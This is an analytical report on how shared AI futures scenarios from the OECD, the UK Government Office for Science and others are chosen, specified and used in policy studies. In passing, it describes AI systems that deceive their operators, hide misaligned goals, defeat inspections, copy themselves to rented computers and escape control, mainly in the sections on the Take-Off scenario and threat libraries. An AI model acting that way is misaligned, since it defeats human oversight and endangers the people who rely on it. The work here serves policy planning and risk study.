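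### Every combination of three declared axes

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) selected threat scenarios to work out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis. They worried that an uncurated collection would be lopsided, and cite as a warning the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of these concerned terrorism, and the list of capabilities that the government derived from them was also skewed toward terrorism.

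They declared the axes beforehand and looked for a scenario in every combination. They took four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. Each class has three axes with two options each, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or needs a human to approve the decisive step. An AI-written worm that escapes from a hobbyist's experiment would be an example of unintended harm from a widely available capability with no human approval.

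The full matrix for rating government capabilities has 28 scenarios rather than the 32 that four classes of eight would make, so a few combinations apparently stayed empty.

When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe. This suits crisis planning, but it makes each scenario something like a reasonable worst case, so the scenarios are no guide to average losses. The team also gave its scenarios no weights and admits that this is not neutral, since the kinds of scenario that are more common in the collection will count for more. A different team would have chosen other axes and ended up with other scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues claim only that others can now see where the bias came from, not that they have removed it.

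### Two rules for a good selection

None of these producers used a formula to choose the final set, but their aims match two formal rules fairly well. Both rules require a list of possible futures and a measure of how different any two are.

One rule, *nearness*, asks that no future be far from a scenario that can stand in for it:

minimise Σ w(x) × (distance from x to the nearest chosen scenario)

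Here x ranges over all possible futures, and w(x) is the weight of future x, such as its probability. Scenarios chosen this way are *representative* in the same sense as the climate pathways.

The other rule, *spread*, asks that the scenarios differ from one another as much as possible:

maximise the smallest distance between any two chosen scenarios

Suppose a single number, such as the size of AI's effect on some industry, describes each possible future, and the futures are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 9. A producer may choose three of them.

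| Chosen scenarios | Total distance, equal weights | Total distance, 9 at a tenth of the weight | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |

With equal weights, selecting for nearness gives scenarios 2, 3 and 9. Only futures 1 and 4 are left out, and each is one step from the nearest scenario. Selecting for spread gives 1, 4 and 9, which are at least three steps apart, but leaves out 3, the most common value on the list.

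If the future at 9 gets a tenth of the weight of the others, choosing by nearness gives 2, 3 and 4. The future at 9 is then five steps from the nearest scenario, but that adds only 0.5 to the total. The choice changes when its weight falls below one fifth of the others'. Choosing by spread ignores weights, so it would keep 9 even if that future had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

Neither official set of AI scenarios includes probabilities, so neither producer had the weights that nearness requires. Mengesha and colleagues rejected probabilities on principle and aimed for variety over likelihood. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because they depend on which scenarios are on the list. In the example, 3 counts three times because it appears three times. If AI forecasters read one another and keep publishing much the same future, that future will gain weight without any new evidence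 for it.

### How far apart are the British scenarios?

In its narratives, the 2026 report scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six axes. A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that the best systems are affordable. A high score for jobs means that AI displaces many workers.

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Jobs | Cooperation |
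|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The simplest measure of distance between two scenarios is the sum of their differences on all axes. For Slow Burn and Open Frontier, this is 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9, out of a maximum of 24.

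| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

No two scenarios are close to identical. The nearest pair is Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and the furthest is Slow Burn and Take-Off. (An annex to the report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access where the narrative gives a 3, but this changes neither result.) A study team with time for only three scenarios could use the spread rule to pick Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Take-Off, which are all at least 12 apart. Choosing by nearness with equal weights would help the team little, because six of the ten possible trios tie for first place.

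These sums treat a point of capability as equal to a point of cooperation, which nobody has shown. They also depend on how the producer divides the axes. The office split jobs and adoption into separate axes, so a scenario with heavy AI use and heavy job losses now differs from Slow Burn on two axes instead of one.

The scores also show that no scenario combines highly capable AI with low adoption, since all three with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this gap. It generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, but says the opposite is possible, particularly if access is tightly restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist.

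Measuring distance alone would miss this gap. For example, an invented future might have capability at 5, adoption and job losses at 1, and every other axis at 3. Slow Burn is the nearest of the five scenarios, at 5 points away, while Take-Off is 12 away. But AI in this future outperforms experts at nearly everything, unlike AI in Slow Burn. A hospital that used Slow Burn to represent this future could badly underestimate its attackers. Take-Off becomes the nearest scenario only if capability counts nearly three times as much as each of the other axes.

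The scenarios also leave out highly capable AI with open access. Open Frontier is the only scenario with an access score above 3, and its capability score is 1. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI covered this combination with highly capable open-source models. The office merged that scenario into Take-Off and kept its theme of AI systems that escape control, but the notable developers in Take-Off have stopped releasing highly capable models as open source. No scenario now combines the highest capability with good security either, as the predecessor of Take-Off did. Five scenarios can't cover every combination, but the report discusses only the gap between capability and adoption as a limitation.

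### Choosing scenarios by where a policy fails

All these producers chose their scenarios before anyone tested a policy on them. In *scenario discovery*, a method Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in *Thinking inside the box* (2010), the test comes first. Analysts run one policy through a computer model under many possible conditions and mark the runs in which it fails. An algorithm then looks for simple sets of conditions that cover many of the failures and few of the successes. Each set becomes a scenario.

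For example, suppose that the identity checks from the hospital example stop half of the attacks that rely on commercial AI models and have no effect on the rest. The saving is then half of the losses multiplied by the share of losses from those attacks. The earlier figures fit this formula if the share is 80% under slow progress and 20% under fast progress. The table gives the saving in billions of dollars for 20 possible futures.

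| Losses without checks, $ billion | Share 20% | Share 40% | Share 60% | Share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The checks cost $0.9 billion, so they lose money in eight of the 20 futures. Four of these eight failures meet the condition "losses are $2 billion". Bryant and Lempert call this fraction of failures the *coverage*, here 50%. The condition's *density* is the fraction of futures meeting it that are failures, here 100%. Three more failures and no successes meet a second condition, "the share is 20% and losses are at most $8 billion". One failure meets neither condition.

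These conditions give the minister two scenarios to worry about. In one, AI-enabled attacks do little damage, and in the other, most of the damage comes from attackers who have switched to models that no identity check can cover. The larger table shows that the checks can cost more than they save even when losses are $8 billion. Comparing only slow and fast progress had suggested that they pay for themselves whenever progress is fast.

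The weakness of scenario discovery for a shared set is that its scenarios depend on the policy being tested. If the checks cost $0.5 billion instead of $0.9 billion, they fail in only three futures, all with losses of $4 billion or less, and the scenario about attackers who switch models largely disappears. A study of another safeguard would produce different scenarios, and the two studies would be as hard to compare as the original hospital pair. The method also needs a model that can turn thousands of assumptions into outcomes, and nobody has such a model for many AI harms.

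A producer could still use scenario discovery to test a shared set, by identifying the conditions under which several important policies fail and checking whether any scenario covers them. For example, identity checks are least effective when attackers can download highly capable models, which is one of the conditions that no scenario in the British set covers.

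## What must a scenario specify before different studies can use it?

Once a producer has chosen its scenarios, each study team must turn them into inputs for its own model. The first hospital team, for example, needs estimates for the four factors in its loss calculation. A scenario can leave out these estimates, but it needs enough detail about AI for two teams to arrive at similar ones independently. The two official scenario sets of 2026 provide only some of that detail.

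### The OECD's numbers

Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario in about a page of text and add two sets of numbers. One set consists of scores on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed to compare AI with people. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human-level performance. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

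| Indicator | Late 2024 | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
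| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning and recognize the limits of one's knowledge. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in a natural environment, including around people.

Whole-number scores are easy to compare but omit a lot of information. In Progress Slows, five of the nine abilities improve by less than one level, so their scores don't change. Progress Stalls has the same scores as late 2024, although its text describes systems like the best of 2025. A cyber team also can't make much use of a score of 4 for problem solving, because nothing connects that score to the share of hospital intrusions an AI system could complete.

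The other set of numbers is more useful to such a team. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the AI takes. Hobbs and colleagues extend METR's trends to mid-2030 for seven types of task.

| Type of task | Starting length, minutes | Doubling time, months | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
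|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | over 1 month | 1 month | over 1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | over 1 month | over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over 1 month |
| Driving without human help | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
| Using a computer | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over 1 month | over 1 month |
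| Using websites | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | over 1 month |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | over 1 month |

### How the OECD derived the task lengths

An annex to the paper explains the method, which changes one assumption per scenario. H is the starting length and d is the doubling time.

- In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once more and then stays at 2H.
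- In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so n doublings take d × (1.3ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.3 months.
- In Progress Continues, the doubling time stays the same, so the length after t months is H × 2^(t ÷ d).
- In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

Evidence collection ended in October 2025, about 56 months before mid-2030. For software in Progress Continues, eight doublings in that time raise the starting value of 137 minutes to 35,072 minutes (137 × 2⁸), or 24 days. In Progress Slows, about 4.7 doublings raise it to 58 hours, or just over two days.

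Under the formula for Progress Accelerates, infinitely many doublings would take only 10 × d = 70 months, so software tasks would become infinitely long in 2031. Hobbs and colleagues cut all their figures off at one month because they expect the measure to stop being informative beyond that. They also call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show that the scenario could arrive in 2034 if each doubling took 3% less time than the last, and would arrive in 2027 if each took 30% less.

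Two figures appear to be wrong. The figure for scientific questions is longer in Progress Slows than in Progress Continues, which can't be right if everything else is equal. The annex also gives the software length for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 217 minutes in one place and 137 in another. The 217 is probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. A team that started from 217 would get 39 days in Progress Continues instead of 24.

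The choice of unit could cause a larger error. The paper converts minutes into 24-hour days, so its 24 days are 585 hours, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. A team that read them as eight-hour working days would enter 192 hours, about a third of the intended figure.

### The British narratives

The Government Office for Science gives much more detail about society and far fewer numbers. Each of its five scenarios includes a narrative with a passage on each of the six critical uncertainties, the scores from 1 to 5, and an outlook to 2040. An annex describes three capability trajectories, which the five scenarios share.

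| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
| Compared with people | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Equal to an average person at most cognitive tasks | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Length of task | Days, in fields where results are easy to check | A month or longer | Any length |
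| AI research | AI speeds it up but does not fully automate it | AI automates a large proportion, with diminishing returns | Automation leads to rapid self-improvement |
| Robots | Repetitive tasks in factories | Some tasks in the outside world | Complex tasks in many industries |

The narratives explain how these capabilities affect people, which the OECD mostly leaves to its readers. But a team that needs a number often has to choose between descriptions that suggest different ones. In the annex, AI on Trajectory 1 completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. In the narrative for Open Frontier, which follows that trajectory, AI automates cyber campaigns that last weeks. Both can be true if a campaign consists of many short tasks, but one cyber team might still use days as its input and another weeks.

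### What three kinds of study still lack

A cyber study needs the price of a given capability, because attackers with limited money will make more attempts if each one is cheap. It also needs the time that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, take to catch up with the best commercial ones. The OECD's scenarios quantify neither. The Government Office for Science puts the current lag at about three months and assumes about 18 months in its Transformation Economy scenario. The lag has shortened in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, but the narratives don't give its length.

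A labour study needs figures for AI adoption in each sector. The British narratives describe finance, technology, professional services and life sciences as fast adopters, but don't give the share of firms or working hours involved. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, and a reader can't tell whether that means half of all accountants use AI every day or nearly all of them do. The office does give a starting point for 2026, when around one in four firms used AI and less than a third of employees in those firms used it.

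A loss-of-control study estimates how likely AI systems are to act against their operators' wishes without anyone being able to stop them. To do this, the team must know what the systems may do without human approval, such as spend money or change software. The team can't infer this from the systems' capabilities alone, because human involvement is partly a design choice, as experts interviewed by Hobbs and colleagues pointed out. For example, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI but grant it very different degrees of autonomy.

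The team also needs to know how far AI automates AI research. "A large proportion" is too vague. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.7 times as fast if AI does 40% of the work and 10 times as fast if it does 90%. CFG's question about whether AI could speed up AI research threefold is easier to use because it has a threshold.

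### From "Progress Continues" to a hospital loss

The first hospital team can now try to derive its inputs from the OECD's Progress Continues scenario. In the table, "given" marks a number stated in the OECD paper, "inferred" marks one calculated from other rows, and "invented" marks one the team had to supply.

| Input for mid-2030 | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, software | 585 hours | Given, as 24 days |
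| Doubling time | 7 months | Given |
| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 5 to 10 | Given |
| Work in one hospital intrusion | 160 hours | Invented |
| Skill at hacking | Same as at software | Invented |
| Delay of open-weight models | 3 months | Invented (the current delay in the British report) |
| 50% horizon, open-weight models | 435 hours | Inferred |
| Chance that AI completes the work | 65% to 70% | Inferred |
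| Chance that defenders fail to stop it | 30% | Invented |
| Cost of one attempt | $2,000 | Invented |
| Yearly budget of one criminal group | $200,000 | Invented |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | Inferred |
| Number of groups | 250 | Invented |
| Damage per success | $2 million | Invented |

The team assumes that criminals use open-weight models. With a delay of three months, these models have a horizon of 585 × 2^(−3 ÷ 7) = 435 hours. To find the chance of success on a 160-hour task, the team also needs to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A simple S-shaped curve gives

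odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^k

The 80% horizon, where the odds of success are 4 to 1, is five to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, so k is between 0.60 and 0.86. This gives a 65% to 70% chance of success on the 160-hour task.

Multiplying everything gives 250 × 100 × 0.67 × 0.3 × $2 million, or about $10 billion a year. This matches the team's original figure only because the inputs were invented to reproduce it. How the result changes with the inputs matters more. If open-weight models lag by 18 months, as in Transformation Economy, their horizon falls to 98 hours and the loss to about $6 billion. If an attempt costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, each group can afford only 10 attempts and the loss falls to $1 billion.

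So two teams could both use Progress Continues, follow the OECD's numbers exactly, and still differ tenfold because of a price the scenario doesn't specify. The assumption that AI is as good at hacking as at software work may be just as unreliable, since real intrusions involve defenders who react. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's data don't directly measure messier kinds of work.

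### When a scenario already contains the answer

Adding detail to fill these gaps can make a scenario less useful. If the scenario already contains the outcome that a study is meant to estimate, the study becomes circular.

The clearest case is Take-Off. In this scenario, the leading AI system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its operators did not intend. It acquired these goals by accident during training, conceals them, and controls critical systems. Write M for the event that the leading system is misaligned. Then

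P(M | Take-Off) = 1

regardless of any evidence about how AI systems learn their goals. A team can use Take-Off to estimate the damage such a system would do, but not how likely one is to arise.

Adding up results across all five scenarios doesn't solve the problem. Only Take-Off has a capability score of 5, and its AI is misaligned, so the set contains no future in which equally capable AI does what its operators intend. Anyone who gives Take-Off a probability of 20% also gives misalignment a probability of at least 20%, without having studied it.

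The scores for security and labour displacement cause the same problem in a milder form. The security score fixes how well defenders keep pace, which settles much of what a cyber study would investigate. In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers replaced by AI find new jobs, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Augmented Growth has the same capability score but far less displacement, largely because it assumes that law, custom and limited computing power keep people involved in most tasks. A labour team that compared the two scenarios and reported the difference in unemployment as a finding would be repeating that assumption.

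The OECD's set mostly avoids this because it scores only capability, but it has a related weakness. Hobbs and colleagues list policy that slows development, on purpose or by accident, among the possible causes of the Progress Slows scenario. A team testing a new licensing rule under that scenario would not know whether a similar rule was already in force.

The Government Office for Science could reply that it built its scenarios, which it describes as deliberately stretching, to test policy and not to estimate risk. A hospital that holds a fire drill also assumes a fire, without trying to learn how often fires occur. A health department can use Take-Off to ask whether its hospitals could keep working if AI systems turned against their operators, and for that purpose the scenario has to include a misaligned system.

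This reply works well for policies that limit damage, but less well for policies that prevent it. Suppose a department wants to test compulsory inspections of AI systems for hidden goals. In Take-Off, the system deceives its operators, attempts to fix it appear to work, and its reasoning is too opaque to check. The scenario therefore comes close to assuming that inspections fail. The office also invites users to ask whether their proposal makes a particular scenario more likely. To answer that for Take-Off, users would have to estimate the chance of misalignment with and without the proposal, which the scenario can't help them do.

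A producer could serve both uses by separating a scenario's conditions from its events. In Take-Off, the conditions are an arms race and very capable, highly autonomous AI with opaque reasoning, and the event is that the AI acquires hidden goals. A loss-of-control team would take only the conditions as given and estimate the chance of the event, while emergency planners would take both as given.

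Whether something is an input or an outcome depends on the study. AI adoption is an input to a labour study but an outcome in a study of why firms adopt it. Removing an outcome from a scenario can also leave other parts of it unexplained. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reduces consumer demand, so a labour team that removes the unemployment has to decide whether the rest of the economy would still look the same.

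### A one-page specification

The model below gives one scenario's values for June 2028, and a full version would have a column for each year. Most of the values are invented. The software horizon starts at 12 hours, the figure the Government Office for Science reports for February 2026, and doubles every seven months, reaching 192 hours after 28 months.

The ranges let study teams carry uncertainty into their results, and the yearly dates let users notice when a scenario no longer matches events. For example, the Progress Continues formula gives a software horizon of only about 3.4 hours for February 2026.

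| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Steady Progress, version 1.0, issued 1 January 2027 |
| Date of values | 30 June 2028 |
| Capability | 50% time horizon in hours of skilled human work. Software: 190 (100–300). Hacking: 100 (30–300) |
| Reliability | 80% time horizon, same unit. Software: 25 (10–60) |
| Cost | Computing cost of one hour of human work replaced, in 2026 US dollars: 12.50 (1–125) |
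| Open-weight delay | Months until a downloadable model matches the best commercial one on the same tasks: 6 (3–18) |
| Adoption | Share of working hours in which staff use AI. Health: 20% (10–35). Finance: 50% (30–70). Other sectors in an attached table |
| Autonomy | Share of AI agents' actions that need no human approval. Payments: 5% (1–20). Software changes: 60% (30–90) |
| AI research | Speed relative to research without AI: 2 times (1.3–3) |
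| Cause | Investment and computing power keep growing at their 2026 rates |
| Values that move together | Low cost goes with a short open-weight delay |
| Exclusions | Laws passed after the issue date, losses from cyberattacks, job losses, misalignment |
| Optional events | Separate sheets for stress tests, such as a misaligned system in control of a power grid |
| Limits on use | Studies that estimate adoption, autonomy or the speed of AI research must not take that variable as an input |
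| Evidence | A label on every value: measured, extrapolated or expert judgement |
| Corrections | A public list of changes. Studies cite the version they used |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or earlier if a measured value leaves its range for that date |

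## How have AI studies used shared scenarios so far?

Climate researchers could combine their results because separate teams ran the same pathways and published what they found. Researchers and governments have used common AI scenarios in several ways since 2023. None of the main documented uses had independent teams work from the same scenario and publish comparable results, though a 2026 survey of economists and other forecasters comes fairly close.

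### Scenarios as background

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include the OECD's four scenarios in the International AI Safety Report's section on AI capabilities by 2030. Each scenario comes with a description of AI in that year, an account of how progress led there and a historical comparison. They conclude that gaps in the evidence make contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

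The next chapter is about risks, but it doesn't work out how each risk differs between the four scenarios, at least in the sections on AI-generated content and on manipulation. These sections review the current evidence, the gaps in it and possible countermeasures. The section on manipulation also discusses future risk, but concludes only that it could rise sharply or level off.

The report's figures allow a rough estimate of how AI's persuasiveness might differ between scenarios. In a study of nearly 77,000 people cited by the report, AI shifted views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points. The report also estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and Progress Continues assumes that compute meets no substantial limits before 2030. Five years of that growth would multiply training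 compute by 3,125, or about 3.5 tenfold increases, adding about 6.3 points. If training runs stopped growing, as they might in Progress Stalls, this source of extra persuasion would disappear.

The 6.3 points are not a reliable estimate, since persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory for several reasons that Bengio and colleagues give. But the calculation separates the part of the risk that depends on AI progress from the part that depends on how people react.

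The report had little scope to do more of this because it summarises existing research. It could compare risks across the OECD's scenarios only if other teams had already studied them, and the OECD published its paper in the same year, which left little time for such studies.

### Scenarios as material for workshops

The British Government Office for Science says that government departments have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the set is in regular demand. It repeats this in the foreword, summary and introduction of its 2026 report, but doesn't name a department, a policy or a resulting change there. A search for named users of either set found none. That is only weak evidence that the scenarios went unused, since civil servants seldom publish such work, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios have changed any decision.

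The office encourages policy teams to add their own narratives and stress tests for their sector to the common baseline. This makes the scenarios more useful to each department, but it doesn't guarantee comparable results. If the health and transport departments both used Open Frontier, one might describe a bad week in a hospital and the other might estimate annual costs. To compare their results, they would need to agree on what to measure as well as what to assume.

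CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* summarises a workshop that the Canadian think tank held in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, discussed several possible futures together. They met under a rule that protects speakers' anonymity and produced one joint summary. This format suits frank discussion, but readers can't see where analysts working separately would have reached different answers.

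An earlier workshop did produce numbers. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently called for a pause in leading AI development, brought together around 20 forecasters and AI experts for two days. As Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, explains, the organisers began with four possible worlds in 2030:

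- In The Pause Perdures, society has chosen to stop AI development at about one generation beyond GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023.
- In Gatekeeper, an international body controls the only superintelligent system and prevents others from building rivals.
- In Accelerando, Diminuendo, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
- In Crash on Takeoff, a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

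The participants listed and ranked developments that could push the world towards each of these futures. They then matched about 20 of the most important ones with possible policies and wrote forecasting questions, most of them about how one event would change the chance of another.

| Event | Condition | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model | Limits on AI systems' access to their own models | 90% | 67% |
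| More than 10 developers at the frontier in 2030 | US limits on computing power for training | 51% | 68% |
| US limits on computing power for training by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 10% | 30% |

The exercise used the four worlds to generate questions but not to analyze the answers. Its medians aren't broken down by world, so readers can't use them to compare how a policy would perform in Gatekeeper and in Accelerando. The worlds would also have been a poor basis for conditional forecasts of catastrophe, because two of them already specify what happens to humanity.

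Five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred advises readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. In another question, the median estimate for the number of developers at the forefront of transformative AI was four, with an upper quartile of seven. That is hard to reconcile with a chance of at least 51% that there will be more than 10, although the two questions may refer to different dates. Participants also gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" catastrophe by 2030, but the definition was broad, requiring only a disaster serious enough for a senior politician from one of five major powers to comment publicly.

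Metaculus later wrote forecasting questions for a different project also called AI Pathways, in which the Foresight Institute describes two futures for 2035. Its scenarios and target year are new, so it can't serve as a second run of the first project.

### Scenarios as a check on a threat library

Mengesha and colleagues used the British scenarios of 2026 within a few months of publication. Their main work was rating government capabilities against their own library of threat scenarios. One such threat might be an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and the government would need the legal power to have the computers shut down.

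The team listed 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each pairing of a capability and a threat scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the threat create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored each capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. They kept the scores separate because a cautious government might select only capabilities with few side effects, while another might accept severe side effects to stop the worst disasters.

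So far, the team has rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. With 28 threat scenarios, that covers 364 of the 1,820 capability-scenario pairings. The team did the ratings itself rather than using an outside panel of experts.

In this small sample, the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most priorities, but much lower when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. Governments could improvise more of what they needed against biological threats and cyberattacks than against loss of control or concentration of power.

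The team used the five British scenarios at the end, as a check. For each threat, they judged whether it could occur in each scenario as written, only in a weaker form, or not at all. Every threat fitted at least two scenarios. Only Slow Burn excluded most of the threats, with 14% remaining possible. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the British government therefore can't dismiss these capabilities as needed only in futures outside its own scenarios.

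The argument shows that the threats are possible in futures the government has described, but not that they are likely. An official who expects something like Slow Burn could accept the exercise and still disregard most of the threats. The check was more useful for revealing that most of the threats in the library imply a world closer to Take-Off. A team that writes its own threats and never compares them with an outside set could easily miss this skew.

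The team didn't rate the capabilities separately for each of the five worlds, so cutting off a rogue system is rated as equally effective in Take-Off and in any milder world where the same threat occurs. In the notation of the hospital example, the ratings apply to a measure m but don't vary with the trajectory s.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They call their collection of ratings "arguably underpowered", describe the comparison with the British scenarios as a first pass and do not claim that their ratings are representative. The paper also gives the library's size as 28 threat scenarios in some places and 29 in the comparison. A second team could show how much the results depend on the raters by rating the same scenarios, and sharing the library would be fairly easy because it draws on published threats and contains no secret intelligence.

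### Scenarios as conditions in a survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, has made the most developed use of shared scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave the same three scenarios to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 401 members of the public and 38 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

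The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance programmer and surpasses people in most other cognitive and physical tasks. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

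The scenarios deliberately leave out adoption. The instructions reminded participants that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay the use of these systems. Leaving adoption out avoids the circularity of building economic effects into a scenario used to estimate them, but each participant has to judge how quickly firms would adopt the technology.

Participants first gave forecasts that reflected everything they believed about the future. They then gave forecasts for each scenario and estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose it as the best match for the world in 2030. The table shows the median forecasts for annual growth in US economic output, averaged over 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the range from the median low estimate (10th percentile) to the median high estimate (90th percentile).

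| Group | Answers on growth | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, overall forecast | Growth after rapid progress | Range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 64 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 47 | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 35 | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 261 | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. They expected it to raise growth by about one percentage point, while AI experts expected more than twice that. Both groups answered the same question about the same scenario, so the gap can't come from one group assuming more capable AI in 2030.

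Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6% in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reproduces the economists' median forecasts for 2050 from the paper: 59.2% in the slow scenario, 57.0% in the moderate one and 55.0% in the rapid one. The economists' range for the rapid scenario is 45.5% to 61.0%, which contains all three medians and is nearly four times as wide as the gap between the slow and rapid medians.

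Participants also estimated the effects of six policies, which is close to what a mitigation study does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists thought a retraining programme would raise labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, in the rapid scenario. They gave the programme a 10% chance of adoption.

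The sample has weaknesses. About 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts the team contacted completed the survey. Participating economists were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a group of well-known economists the team had also approached. Karger and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for differences in experience and location, and report that this made little difference to their main results.

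### How much disagreement did the scenarios remove?

Because everyone answered under the same scenarios, Karger and colleagues could split the variation in the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

The second part, which measures how much depends on which scenario comes true, was small. The blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes the team's figure of 5.2%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they expect different rates of AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that the pace of progress is the main source of disagreement.

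A rough calculation from the labour force forecasts suggests that most of the variation remains even when everyone accepts the same scenario. The economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, which makes the variance between the scenario medians about 2.1. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the range in the rapid scenario implies a variance of about 37 within that scenario. Differences between scenarios then account for about 5% of the total variance if the other two scenarios have equally wide ranges, and about 14% if their ranges are half as wide.

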